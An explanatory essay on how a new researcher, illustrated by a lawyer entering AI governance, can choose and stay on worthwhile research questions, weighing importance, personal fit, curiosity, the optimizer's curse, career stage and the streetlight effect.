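PW is how worthwhile the project is to pursue. EEG is the expected gain in knowledge, which is the sum of the gain from each possible result multiplied by its probability. C is the cost. Fischer doubts that anyone can fill in these numbers for foundational research, since nobody can list all the possible results or measure knowledge and money in the same unit. But some projects can be compared without the numbers. If two projects cost about the same, the one with the higher expected gain is the better choice. The comparison is harder when the project with the higher expected gain also costs more.

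Fischer is mainly concerned with gains in knowledge and leaves most practical benefits aside, so Ruth has to replace EEG with her own idea of importance. She valued the deadline question at 15 units and the definitions question at 0.8. If each also has an average of 10 units of benefits that nobody can foresee, the totals become 25 and 10.8. The deadline question still ranks first, but it is now worth only 2.3 times as much as the definitions question, instead of 19 times. The order would change only if the definitions question had over 14.2 more units of unforeseen value than the deadline question, and Ruth has no reason to expect that.

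Even very poor foresight is better than none. If a researcher's estimates had a correlation of 0.3 with what questions are really worth, and both followed a bell curve, she would pick the better of two questions about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For a project that takes a year, this small advantage would justify spending an afternoon on the estimate, but not six months.

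People can also sometimes tell that a project will be useful in ways they can't yet specify. A genome database, for example, may become useful only years later, when other scientists use it for things its builders hadn't imagined. Ruth's table of aviation reports could help people with questions quite different from hers. Others seem less likely to reuse her essay on galactic politics, unless it contains a new idea.

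Fischer describes other ways to prepare for surprises. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to expect the Large Hadron Collider to reveal something new even if the Higgs boson didn't exist. Ruth can similarly look for questions where each likely answer would be useful to somebody. She can also collect more detail than her question needs, because broad observations can reveal unexpected results. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found radiation left over from the early universe while trying to get rid of background noise in a radio antenna.

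The chance of unforeseen uses is therefore a good reason for a field to support some research with no visible application, and this fits Bostrom's view that some people should be free to follow their curiosity. But it is a weak reason for Ruth to choose the space question, because almost any question, including those that bore her, might have unforeseen uses.

### Ten ideas and a senior reader

Curiosity is a more useful guide for people with a record of being curious about the right things, which new researchers don't have yet. The readings for BlueDot's *Unit 9*, part of a course on AI governance, include advice for new researchers from someone who was near the end of a PhD in the field and had spent about two and a half years at the Future of Humanity Institute.

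The advice is to behave like the founder of a start-up, who expects most ideas to fail and tests cheap versions on customers. In research, the customers are potential readers. The researcher estimated that 80 to 100 per cent of a beginner's project ideas are bad, even though the favourite will seem excellent at the time. An idea here includes a topic, a way of framing the problem, and some arguments or results that the project might produce.

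Beginners should write out at least ten ideas and ask someone more senior to rank the best few. Someone who presents a single idea will probably get polite interest whether or not the idea is good. Beginners should also watch for real interest, when a colleague can't stop thinking about a puzzle, and rebuild the project around that exact question. With more experience, researchers can rely more on their own curiosity.

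Some invented numbers show why the list helps. If 90 per cent of someone's ideas are bad, a single idea has a 10 per cent chance of being good. A list of ten has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one good idea, provided the ideas don't tend to fail for the same reasons. The senior colleague still has to spot it. If their ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with the ideas' true value, their favourite out of ten will be better than an average idea by about 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ideas vary). A perfect judge's favourite would be better by 1.54, so a mediocre judge provides less than a third of the possible improvement, but ranking ten ideas takes them only a few minutes.

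The researcher gave two examples from their own career. In the first, OpenAI published a blog post about GPT-2, an early language model, and many AI researchers criticised it on Twitter. The researcher, then a PhD student, was supposed to be doing something else that day but spent it collecting and cataloguing the tweets. Colleagues were surprisingly excited by the result, so the researcher extended the analysis and later made GPT-2 a case study in their PhD.

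The other example began with interviews in which some AI researchers argued that if criminals could misuse GPT-2, its makers should release it openly, because defenders could then use it too, for instance to detect machine-written text. The student recognised this argument from computer security, where publicising a flaw encourages the software's makers to fix it. But misuse of an AI model might have no such easy fix. The student mentioned this in passing at a GovAI meeting, where a colleague called it interesting and original, and Dafoe was enthusiastic. The resulting paper, written with Dafoe, became the student's most successful.

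In both cases the student found the idea by neglecting other work to follow their curiosity, then chose it partly because other people were interested. The examples don't show that a beginner should wait for a senior colleague to suggest a topic, although the student thought such suggestions would be ideal if senior people had time to make them.

In a third project, colleagues were lukewarm about a rough idea for safer ways to give people access to AI systems. The researcher went ahead anyway, and people became excited once they saw a draft. The researcher said that by then they had enough experience to trust their own ideas more. People may also be bad at judging an idea before anyone has developed it, in which case ranking ten short descriptions will sometimes put the best one near the bottom.

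In the examples, success also mostly means a good response from readers. A paper can excite a whole institute without changing any decision outside it. The advice partly accounts for this by telling beginners to check that their best possible result would be action-relevant. Ruth should check that before she looks at the ranking, because a senior colleague might rank her ideas by how enjoyable they'd be to discuss.

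Following other people's interest can also lead to work that somebody else would have done anyway. A critic made this complaint about an alignment researcher whose method, as the critic understood it, was to start with whatever seemed quick and easy and pay attention to what others were talking about. In Ruth's formula, such projects would have a low f. The researcher replied that the method suits people who think good research agendas already exist and need more researchers. It does not suit anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get enough work.

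### Whether training improves taste or replaces it

The start-up advice began an argument about how far junior researchers should defer. One commenter thought the advice suited AI governance better than fields that don't yet agree on what the problem is, because senior people in AI governance can divide a large problem into parts and hand them out. He also thought the best early-career work in AI safety had come from people who ignored authority, followed their curiosity and reasoned from first principles. One of his examples was a paper on *mesa-optimisers*, AI systems that develop their own goals during training.

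Another commenter disagreed with nearly all of this. He pointed out that the junior researchers on the mesa-optimiser paper had talked a lot with people at MIRI and elsewhere while writing it, which is close to what the advice recommends. He guessed that more than 95 per cent of new AI PhD students at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad ideas, and that over 80 per cent of graduates would call their early ideas significantly worse than their later ones. Beginners often don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on experience, and cleverness rarely makes up for this.

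His critic, who taught at a selective programme for school pupils and first-year university students, was more optimistic and thought about 20 per cent of them had generally good ideas. Both figures are guesses about unusual groups, and the two commenters didn't share a standard for "good". The figures are also closer than they look, since even the critic thought that about four in five of these students didn't have generally good ideas.

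Another disagreement was about what a survey of graduates would prove. Three years of training can change people's taste, and they then judge their old ideas by the new taste. Suppose a student arrives with an important question that no professor studies, and gradually swaps it for a similar one that has supervisors and journals for it. By the fourth year, the student may sincerely call the old question naive. The student would give the same survey answer whether the training had improved their judgement or made it worse.

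The critic's example was quantum physics, where he suspected that scientists could have discovered much of the basis of quantum computing decades earlier. In his account, many students were curious about what quantum mechanics meant, but their advisers told them to "shut up and calculate", and they learned to prefer difficult integrals to simple questions about foundations. The other commenter called this a just-so story and said he didn't know the subject well enough to judge it. The story is a guess about what would have happened, and it leaves out how many students followed similar curiosity and found nothing. But it describes how a whole field could lose good questions without anyone noticing.

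The defender of deference agreed that replacing the question would be bad, and that people shouldn't defer when no relevant experts exist. Even then, he would consider researching another area for a couple of years before returning to the original question. He still thought any particular beginner's intuition was more likely to be wrong than right.

A third commenter recalled an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton gave roughly the opposite advice. Hinton thought that people with good intuitions should trust them, and that people with bad ones wouldn't become good researchers whatever they did. The commenter was suspicious of this advice because Hinton's early bet on neural networks succeeded, and people don't interview those whose bets failed. But he worried that advice to defer could be good for most individuals and still hurt the field, if it discouraged the few people whose original ideas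 would have mattered most.

Whether new researchers should follow their curiosity depends on how valuable the rare successes are. Imagine 100 new researchers who would each produce 5 units of value, 500 in total, by working on what senior people suggest. If they follow their own ideas instead, 99 of them produce 1 unit each and one makes a major discovery. The field gains from this only if the discovery is worth more than 401 units, and even then 99 of the 100 would have produced more by deferring. People who think a few strange ideas produce most of a field's progress will therefore give beginners different advice from people who think steady work does, even if they agree about how bad most first ideas are.

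A researcher can defer to experts early on and trust their own judgement later. The defender of deference suggested switching after about three years. He also distinguished between a recommendation that an expert makes in five minutes and several hours of repeated feedback, and he didn't recommend taking a project idea from a senior person and then working on it alone. MATS has generally not accepted participants without a mentor, because it thinks learning from experienced people is extremely useful even for those who will later do original research.

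How much a researcher should defer to others also depends on the job. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, distinguishes research leads, who often come up with agendas and themes, from research helpers, who mostly carry out projects that leads have proposed. A helper with little research taste can still do good work if the lead has chosen well, but a lead with poor taste can waste several people's time. Someone who hopes to become a lead therefore needs to practise choosing questions while their mistakes do little harm, which they can't do if they always accept someone else's choice.

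Ruth is new to AI governance but is an experienced lawyer. When a clause in the reporting bill makes her uneasy, the feeling comes from years of seeing which clauses caused trouble, so she should probably investigate it even if she can't explain it yet. Her fascination with other star systems isn't based on similar experience. Her hunches about the far future might still be right, but nobody has had a chance to test them.

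She could write down ten questions, including two or three about space, mark the ones she most wants to answer, and send the list without the marks to the legislative lawyer and two senior governance researchers. If one of the researchers writes back with a page about asteroid claims, she has learned that the topic interests someone else. She should then ask that researcher what a government would do differently if it knew the answer.

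## Combining importance, fit and curiosity

Ruth has a rough value for each of her questions, some evidence about how well she would do on each, and a good idea of which one she'd enjoy. These favour different questions, so she needs a rule for combining them. Under the *multiplication rule*, she multiplies each question's value by her fit for it and picks the question with the highest result. Under the *threshold rule*, she sets a minimum importance and, from the questions above it, picks the one that suits and interests her most. Under the *importance-first rule*, she picks the most important question she can bear to work on.

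### Where the rules disagree

Suppose Ruth is choosing among three questions. The numbers are invented, and each value is what a typical researcher would achieve by working on that question.

| Question | Value for a typical researcher | Ruth's fit | Value × fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How inspectors could verify a limit on AI training | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| How to protect employees who report incidents | 12 | 3 | 36 |
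| Whether courts should accept incident reports as evidence | 9 | 5 | 45 |

The multiplication rule favours the question about courts. The threshold rule, with a minimum of 10 units, favours employee protection. The importance-first rule favours inspections, provided she can tolerate months of technical reading.

80,000 Hours recommends two of these rules together. Its formula in *personal fit* is the multiplication rule:

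total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

The same article then advises people to find some high-impact paths first and choose among them by fit, which is the threshold rule. The two rules agree if everything above the minimum is about equally important, or if nobody can tell which option is more important. In Ruth's table, inspections are worth about eight times as much as employee protection, so she would lose information by treating them as equal. Under the threshold rule, she would also reject her best option, the question about courts, because it is one unit below the minimum.

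The multiplication rule is right if the numbers are right, but fit is easy to inflate. Joris (2024), in *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, described meeting newcomers to effective altruism who used "personal fit" to justify plans they already had. For example, they had studied climate change and felt motivated by it, so they concluded that their fit was good and that working on it must be the best thing they could do. One commenter suggested that people can easily misuse fit this way because it's imprecise and they can claim to know their own better than anyone else does. Another defended the newcomers, pointing out that someone who moves into AI safety without much enthusiasm will compete with people who find it easier to work hard on it.

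The threshold rule gives some protection, because it excludes any question below the minimum, however enthusiastic Ruth is about it. She could still talk herself into a higher estimate of importance, so she should set the minimum before she scores her favourites. A graduate student writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022) offered a milder version of the rule. Many PhD students are undecided between several projects, so telling them to follow their passion doesn't help much. Asking which project would do more to improve the world gives them a "helpful boundary".

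*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, by tsvibt, comes closest to defending the importance-first rule. After about a decade of work on the hardest parts of AI alignment, tsvibt warns that people who take them up will probably get less funding, mentorship and collaboration than they would elsewhere. But tsvibt also tells people to avoid unnecessary sacrifices and thinks it's fine to refuse, though those who do should admit it instead of taking a loosely related job and pretending that it addresses the core problem.

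Karnofsky is more cautious, arguing on his blog Cold Takes that it is bad to rush into an important AI job that is a mediocre fit, and that it can be better to build skills while waiting for a great fit. The importance-first rule works well when questions differ far more in importance than people differ in fit. In Ruth's table, following the rule means she produces a third less value than she could have.

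It's also hard to know in advance what work you can bear. Someone asked on a forum, *Should I force myself to work on AGI alignment?* A public-policy graduate replied that they too had assumed they were the wrong sort of person for technical research, but had tried some anyway and found, to their surprise, that they weren't a terrible fit.

### Counting curiosity once

Ruth can easily count her fit twice. The formula V = p × q × G × f gives her 15 units for the deadline question, which already includes her fit because p is her own chance of reaching a usable answer. If a typical researcher's chance is 0.2 and hers is 0.3, her fit is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and the question is worth 10 units if a typical researcher works on it and 15 if she does. Multiplying the 15 by 1.5 again would wrongly give 22.5.

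Curiosity can also be counted twice. Suppose a question is worth 5 units if it bores a researcher and 7.5 if it interests her, because she'd put in more hours. If she then adds a 50 per cent bonus for interest, the question reaches 11.25 units and wrongly beats a rival worth 9. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* treats natural interest in a topic as one part of a person's ability to contribute, alongside talent, experience and temperament, so an estimate of ability made that way already includes interest.

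Curiosity about a question can also be a clue that it involves an important gap that is easy to miss. If Ruth's record shows that her curiosity tends to lead her to such gaps, she should raise her estimate of the question's importance, again only once.

The remaining consideration is mainly her own wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* takes impact and fit out of job satisfaction, because it counts them elsewhere, and leaves "supportive conditions" such as absorbing work, likeable colleagues and reasonable hours. The reference entry *Career framework* recombines the parts by adding career capital (skills, connections and credentials), impact and supportive conditions, then multiplying the total by fit. Multiplying by fit is odd for some of the conditions, such as the commute, which doesn't become more pleasant when someone is better at the job.

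Ruth could instead decide how much value she'd give up for four months of work she enjoys. If she would give up a fifth, an enjoyable question has to be worth at least 12 units to replace the deadline question. 80,000 Hours suggests that more altruistic people should give their own satisfaction less weight. Ruth can't determine that weight by estimating her productivity, because it depends on her values.

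### Why the top-ranked question is usually overrated

Whichever rule Ruth uses, the question she ranks first will probably be less valuable than she estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if her estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours questions she has overestimated as well as valuable ones.

Their simplest example has three options that are each worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value overestimates that option by 0.85 on average.

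The average disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction* (2007) puts it at 0.54, rather than the original paper's 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation of error apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time in that case, and 92 per cent of the time when the true values are two standard deviations apart.

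Builders face a similar problem when they compete for a contract, because the lowest bidder has often underestimated the costs. Companies that test product changes face it too. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that companies often overestimate the effects of the changes they choose to launch.

A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), emphasises that a decision-maker whose estimate is inflated may still have picked the best available option. If Ruth is equally unsure about all her questions, she should usually still take the one that ranks first.

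Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated this with 30 imaginary charities, half "grounded" and half "speculative". Both kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and using raw estimates to choose between the top-rated charity of each kind gave the wrong answer about 70 per cent of the time. Always choosing the top-rated grounded charity would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

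Smith and Winkler's remedy is to *shrink* each estimate, which means moving it towards what one would have guessed before looking closely:

shrunken estimate = a × estimate + (1 − a) × prior guess

a = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

For titotal's grounded charities, the standard deviation of the errors was half that of the true values, so a was 0.8. For the speculative charities, it was twice that of the true values, so a was 0.2. After shrinking the estimates, titotal chose a grounded charity 90 per cent of the time and made the right choice about 75 per cent of the time.

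### A question that looks 100 times as important

The method works best when importance is measured on a logarithmic scale, because Ruth's estimates come from multiplying uncertain factors. On a log10 scale, a gap of 1 means ten times as important and a gap of 2 means 100 times.

Suppose one question looks 100 times as important as another, which is a gap of 2 on a base-10 log scale. Suppose also that the true importance of questions like these has a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale, so about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of 3.2 of the typical question. If Ruth's errors have a standard deviation of 1, she is typically wrong by a factor of about ten. Then a is 1 / (1 + 2²), or 0.2, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.4. She should therefore expect the first question to be 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as important as the second.

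If she can halve the standard deviation of her errors to 0.5, a rises to 0.5. The gap then shrinks only to 1, so the expected difference is tenfold.

Now suppose Ruth would achieve four times as much, relative to a typical researcher, on the question that looks less important. In the first case she should choose it, because 4 is more than 2.5. In the second case she should choose the question that looks more important, because 10 is more than 4.

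| Standard deviation of the errors | a | Expected gap in importance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 40 times |

Better evidence about importance should therefore reduce the weight Ruth gives to fit. Under the first set of assumptions, she can barely tell which questions matter. The question that seems more important has about a 74 per cent chance of being so, and a modest advantage in fit is enough to decide between them. If she learns enough to trust her estimates, as in the second set, that chance rises to about 98 per cent, and she should be willing to take the question that seems more important even if it suits her much less.

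The result holds if Ruth had no reason beforehand to think either question more important, and if the questions are alike in everything else that affects their value. It also requires that the logarithms of true importance and of her errors follow bell curves, that her errors are independent and tend to be equally large for both questions, and that her estimates are right on average.

The case also treats her fourfold advantage in fit as known, but it is an estimate too. If her errors about fit vary as much as true differences in fit, a is 0.5 and she should expect only a twofold advantage. She would then choose the question that looks more important even in the first case, since 2 is less than 2.5. A researcher who shrinks her estimates of importance but not of fit will give fit too much weight.

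The most doubtful assumption is probably how much questions differ in importance. If true importance had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, errors of 1 would still leave an expected gap of about 40 times, and fit would rarely change which question to choose. Sempere's six participants gave estimates of the relative value of research works that differed by many orders of magnitude, so Ruth can't look up the right figure. People who think a few questions matter enormously more than the rest will reasonably give fit less weight than people who think most serious questions are similarly important.

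80,000 Hours made a less formal version of this correction in *A framework for comparing global problems*, most of which it wrote in 2017. The framework scores problems on a scale where every two points mean a factor of ten, with up to four more points for personal fit. By these scores, some problems were 10,000 times as pressing as others, but 80,000 Hours didn't believe the differences were that large. A very high score might come from an undetected mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant might prove useful in unexpected ways. When *a* is 0.2, an apparent 10,000-fold difference shrinks to about sixfold.

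80,000 Hours had "a reasonable level of confidence" in a difference of four points, which represents a factor of 100. Ruth's first case suggests that this could be too confident for macrostrategy, where errors by a factor of ten seem easy to make. The fit scale also has a weakness. Someone with no relevant skills or motivation gets zero points and someone with a reasonable fit gets two, which implies that the first person has a tenth of the second's impact. But 80,000 Hours also thinks that totally demotivated people achieve almost nothing.

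Ruth's estimate for the space question needs to shrink more than her estimate for the deadline question because its error is larger. Suppose a typical question is worth 1 unit and true values again have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. She valued the deadline question at 15 units, which shrinks to 3.9 with an error of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Her optimistic estimate for the space question was 50 units, which shrinks to 1.3 with an error of 2 orders of magnitude. The deadline question is now worth about three times as much as the space question, or a little over twice as much after accounting for the small chance that the space question is worth far more.

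She might reply that space questions vary more in true value than questions about reporting laws. But titotal points out that only the ratio between the spread of her errors and the spread of the true values matters. If both spreads were four times as large for space questions, she should shrink her estimates for both kinds of question by the same factor.

In practice nobody can observe these spreads directly. Estimates can also share errors. If Ruth is wrong about how much the reporting bill matters, she's wrong about both of her questions on it, and the mistake cancels when she compares them. Shrinking her estimates as if their errors were independent would then shrink the difference between them too much. titotal adds that relying on gut feeling doesn't avoid the problem, because people can overrate things that way too.

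Some estimates may already include a correction. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, multiplied the results of one deworming study by 0.13 because they looked too good to trust. titotal thought adding a full correction for the optimiser's curse on top would be a mistake, since both corrections partly address the same lucky result. If Ruth lowered q because the evidence seemed weak, she shouldn't shrink V again for the same reason.

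### Career stage, learning and burnout

Ruth has so far compared only what each question would produce directly, but a project can also make a researcher better at later projects. Like a trial of fit, this benefits a student more than someone near retirement. Suppose a researcher's later work is worth 20 units a year. One project is worth 10 units now and raises the value of all later work by 1 per cent, while another is worth 15 units now and does not improve later work. The first project is worth 18 units in total to a student with 40 years left, who should take it, but only 11 to a professor with five years left, who should take the second.

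This is why 80,000 Hours tells people early in their careers to put career capital ahead of immediate impact. In *personal fit*, it also multiplies career capital by fit, because people who do well gain more skills, contacts and credibility. Good fit therefore has two separate benefits for a student, one in the current project and one in later projects, so considering both isn't double counting.

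Giving fit more weight doesn't necessarily mean giving curiosity more weight. A contributor to the forum discussion *Your goal isn't really to get a job* advised people starting in policy to earn trust by doing great work on their assigned agenda, even if they would prefer other topics. A student also has less evidence about their own fit than someone with 20 papers, so they should shrink their estimate of it further. An established researcher may judge importance more accurately, which is another reason for them to give fit less weight, but only if their experience is relevant to the question.

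Sometimes the best reason to try a question is to find out whether it's worth pursuing. Suppose one line of work reliably yields 10 units a year. Another has a 20 per cent chance of yielding 40 a year and otherwise yields 2, for an average of 9.6. Someone with a single year should choose the reliable one. Someone with five years should try the other first, because they can keep it if it succeeds and switch after a year if it doesn't. That plan yields about 74 units on average, compared with 50 from the reliable work.

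It depends on the researcher being able to tell after a year which kind of question they have. If the year brings no useful feedback, they will carry on with the uncertain work and average only 48 units over the five years. So the value of learning is a stronger argument for trying uncertain work in AI governance, where a legislator may respond within months, than in macrostrategy. 80,000 Hours used to list "exploration value" as a separate factor when comparing jobs, but later removed it after finding it a little confusing. The organisation still thinks trying things out is often the most important step.

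Burnout can make dull work less valuable than it first appears. Ruth's estimate of p should already include the chance that she gives up during a project, but exhaustion can also damage her later work. Suppose a dull question is worth 15 units but brings a 10 per cent chance of losing six months of later work, worth 4 units a month. The expected loss is 2.4 units, which reduces the question's value to 12.6. She should then prefer an enjoyable question worth 13, even if she gives her own happiness no weight.

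80,000 Hours thinks people who don't enjoy their jobs are more likely to burn out, but gives no figure. It would almost never encourage anyone to pursue a career they dislike, though that advice is less convincing for a single short project.

If Ruth estimates a 2 per cent chance of burning out during the four months she would spend on the deadline question, the expected loss is about half a unit, far too little to change her choice. The risk would be more serious if she planned to spend the next three years on reporting forms, so she could take the deadline question now without committing to the subject after February.

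## How research drifts towards questions that matter little

Suppose Ruth chooses the deadline question and starts in October. She could still spend most of the winter on something else, because researchers usually move to unimportant questions gradually. If she changes her question slightly six times, and each version is 80 per cent as important as the last, none of the changes would look like a mistake, but she would end up with a question only 26 per cent as important as the one she chose.

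### Swapping a hard question for an easier one

Doctors once routinely gave heart-attack patients drugs that smoothed out irregular heartbeats. Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* describes how cardiologists realised in the early 1990s that the drugs were also killing about 56,000 patients a year. The important question was whether patients lived, but heartbeats were quicker to measure.

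A researcher usually makes this mistake in stages. They can't measure what they care about, so they measure something related, and after a few months they forget that it was a stand-in. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call an extreme version the *McNamara fallacy*, in which people measure what is easy, disregard what they can't quantify, presume that it's unimportant and finally deny that it exists.

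Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for better solid materials for batteries. AI tools can propose materials with whatever property a researcher specifies, such as how well they conduct ions. But the obstacle may be that no factory could make the material in bulk, and someone has to judge that before using the tool. Bisht and colleagues think scientists who use AI mostly start with the tool and look for problems that suit it. They argue this in a position paper and didn't measure how often it happens.

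Ruth wants to know whether early warnings prevent further harm. The aviation records give the date of every notice but rarely show what anyone did about it, so she could easily end up counting how many airlines filed within 24 hours instead. If 95 per cent did, the lawyer would learn that a short deadline is feasible, but not whether it prevents further harm. Ruth could notice that she has changed the question if her draft's introduction is about preventing harm but all its tables are about punctuality.

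She can also ask whether the easier question could have a good answer while the original has a bad one. Here it could, because airlines might file every notice on time without anyone reading them. She should therefore trace what happened after some of the notices, even if she has time for only ten. Studying the easier question is fine when someone has checked that its answer tracks the answer to the original.

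### Working where the data are

Discover explains such errors with an old joke about a drunk man looking for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there, even though he lost it somewhere else. The *streetlight effect* is the tendency to work where data and methods are plentiful.

Good data are an advantage because they raise the chance of a usable answer. Suppose Ruth has a 0.4 chance of answering a question that public records cover well, and a 0.1 chance of answering a harder one that they don't. If an answer to the well-documented question is only a tenth as likely to change a decision, that question is worth 0.4 times as much as the harder one, other things being equal. If an answer is half as likely to change a decision, the well-documented question is worth twice as much, and she should choose it.

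The effect can also sustain itself. Existing data make the next study easier, and that study produces more data and tools, which make further work on the topic easier still.

Human genes are a good place to measure this, because biologists can list them and count the papers on each. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of genes to predict how many papers had been published on each one. For 12,948 genes with complete data, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. Using only 15 features, including a gene's length and how much of its product appears in certain tissues, worked nearly as well. Biologists already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study by traditional methods.

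Researchers also kept returning to genes that had been studied early. Genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 made up 16 per cent of all genes but 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least-studied ones to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait, but they received about 13 times as much attention. The difficulty of studying neglected genes no longer fully explained this gap. About 27 per cent of genes had never had a full paper, but 83 per cent of those already had data that could help someone plan an experiment.

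These figures don't show how much attention each gene deserves, since a gene that is three times as likely to matter shouldn't necessarily get three times as many papers. The method is even harder to apply to existential risk, where nobody has a complete list of questions or an agreed sign of importance. Stoeger and colleagues suspect that the pattern holds in other fields, but they didn't test this. Still, the study gives Ruth a reason not to treat a long list of papers on a topic as strong evidence that it matters, because the topic may have been easy to study early on.

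Researchers can bring old habits into new and urgent fields. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers had so far studied the genes that large experiments linked to the disease only if those genes were already well studied before the pandemic. This was an early look, and nobody yet knew how important each gene was. AI governance also draws people from older fields, who bring their favourite cases and methods.

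*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about cause. Some human genes overlap with those of laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, so scientists prioritised collecting data on them. Hoelzemann and colleagues used this overlap to separate the effect of having data from the effect of a gene's importance. Diseases with early evidence of a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. In a laboratory experiment, showing people the value of one enticing project also led to fewer breakthroughs, because more of them left the searching to others.

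A good early result can do harm by discouraging further search. Suppose one of ten projects is known to be worth 60 units. Of the other nine, one is worth 200 and the rest are worth 10 each, but nobody knows which is which. An unknown project is worth about 31 on average, so someone with a single try should choose the known one. A group with many tries would do better to search for the project worth 200, but each member would prefer somebody else to do it.

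AI tools may make the streetlight effect stronger. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI, then placed papers in a mathematical space where similar ones are close together. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely in this space than batches of other papers. Scientists used AI disproportionately in areas with plenty of data, and funding priorities had almost no relation to where they used it.

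Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. Individual scientists therefore have a reason to adopt AI even if their field ends up studying fewer topics.

Hao and colleagues' figure of 4.63 per cent is the gap between AI papers and other papers, though they describe AI as shrinking the range of topics that science covers. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so science as a whole can't have narrowed by nearly that much. They also acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the gap. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar concentration using a different method and 227 million works from 46 fields, which makes the gap more credible.

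New tools can weaken the streetlight effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After AlphaFold2's release, basic research grew more on proteins whose structures had been unavailable than on those with known structures. An older study of human proteins, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), likewise concludes that scientists become much less reluctant to explore neglected parts of the genome once they have the tools. Sometimes the best response to the streetlight effect is to create the missing resources, for example by collecting a dataset that nobody has.

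Hao and colleagues left out political science and philosophy, and much macrostrategy uses no dataset. Researchers in these fields may be drawn to what is easy to study, such as a body of public law, a well-documented historical case or an AI model that anyone can download. They may also be drawn to whatever a chatbot suggests. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading AI models for scientific hypotheses in two fields and found that the models' answers converged. If researchers in a small field all ask such models what to study, they may get much the same suggestions.

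Ruth should be suspicious if her only reason for using aviation records is that they're online. She can ask which industry's records she would choose if all were equally easy to get. Perhaps she'd choose chemical plants, because the companies that run them investigate their own accidents, as AI companies do. She should then find out how much work it would take to get those records. It might take two weeks and three phone calls, which she has time for.

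### Following subquestions too far

A 2025 forum post about AI governance gives the example of someone training for a marathon. They could go for a run, buy better shoes, read reviews to find the best shoes, install a faster browser to load the reviews, or learn HTML to choose a browser. Each step helps with the one before, but learning HTML is a terrible way to prepare for a marathon.

Research questions can form the same kind of chain. To recommend a deadline, Ruth needs to know whether early notices prevented accidents. To find that out, she needs a rule for when one event causes another, which leads her to the philosophy of causation. Suppose there's a 40 per cent chance that what she learns about accidents changes her recommendation, a 20 per cent chance that a better rule changes what she concludes about accidents, and a 5 per cent chance that the philosophy changes her rule. The chance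 that the philosophy changes her recommendation is then 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.4 per cent.

People lose track of this because they compare each question only with the one just above it. Causation does matter to the rule, and the rule to the evidence. Two signs of trouble are that Ruth needs three or four "which would help me" clauses to explain what she did today, and that her notes keep growing while the draft recommendation hasn't changed for a month.

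She can check whether the subquestion matters by writing down its plausible answers and seeing how each would affect the recommendation. If two theories of causation both lead to a 24-hour notice, she can pick either and mention the other in a footnote. She can also decide how many days to spend on a subquestion before she starts, though she may need to extend the limit if she finds something that undermines the main question.

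A subquestion can turn out to matter more than the original question. If Ruth discovers that investigators in every industry misjudge causes in the same way, she may want to change projects. She should then openly compare the new question with the old one, including what the lawyer would lose if Ruth switched, instead of continuing to call the new question background work.

### Writing for reviewers and colleagues

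Researchers need publications, grants and their colleagues' respect. Reviewers and colleagues find familiar kinds of work easiest to judge. A researcher who gets a warm response to one part of a project will naturally do more of that part next time, and after several projects these responses have determined which question the researcher studies.

*Functionally Enigmatic Genes* describes a bandwagon effect in genetics, where researchers gather around the genes they collectively think important. After two decades of intense analysis, more than a third of protein-coding genes still had almost no literature or known function. Stoeger and colleagues found that even American grants meant for exploratory or innovative research closely reproduced this imbalance. They also thought that studying neglected genes could put junior scientists' careers at risk.

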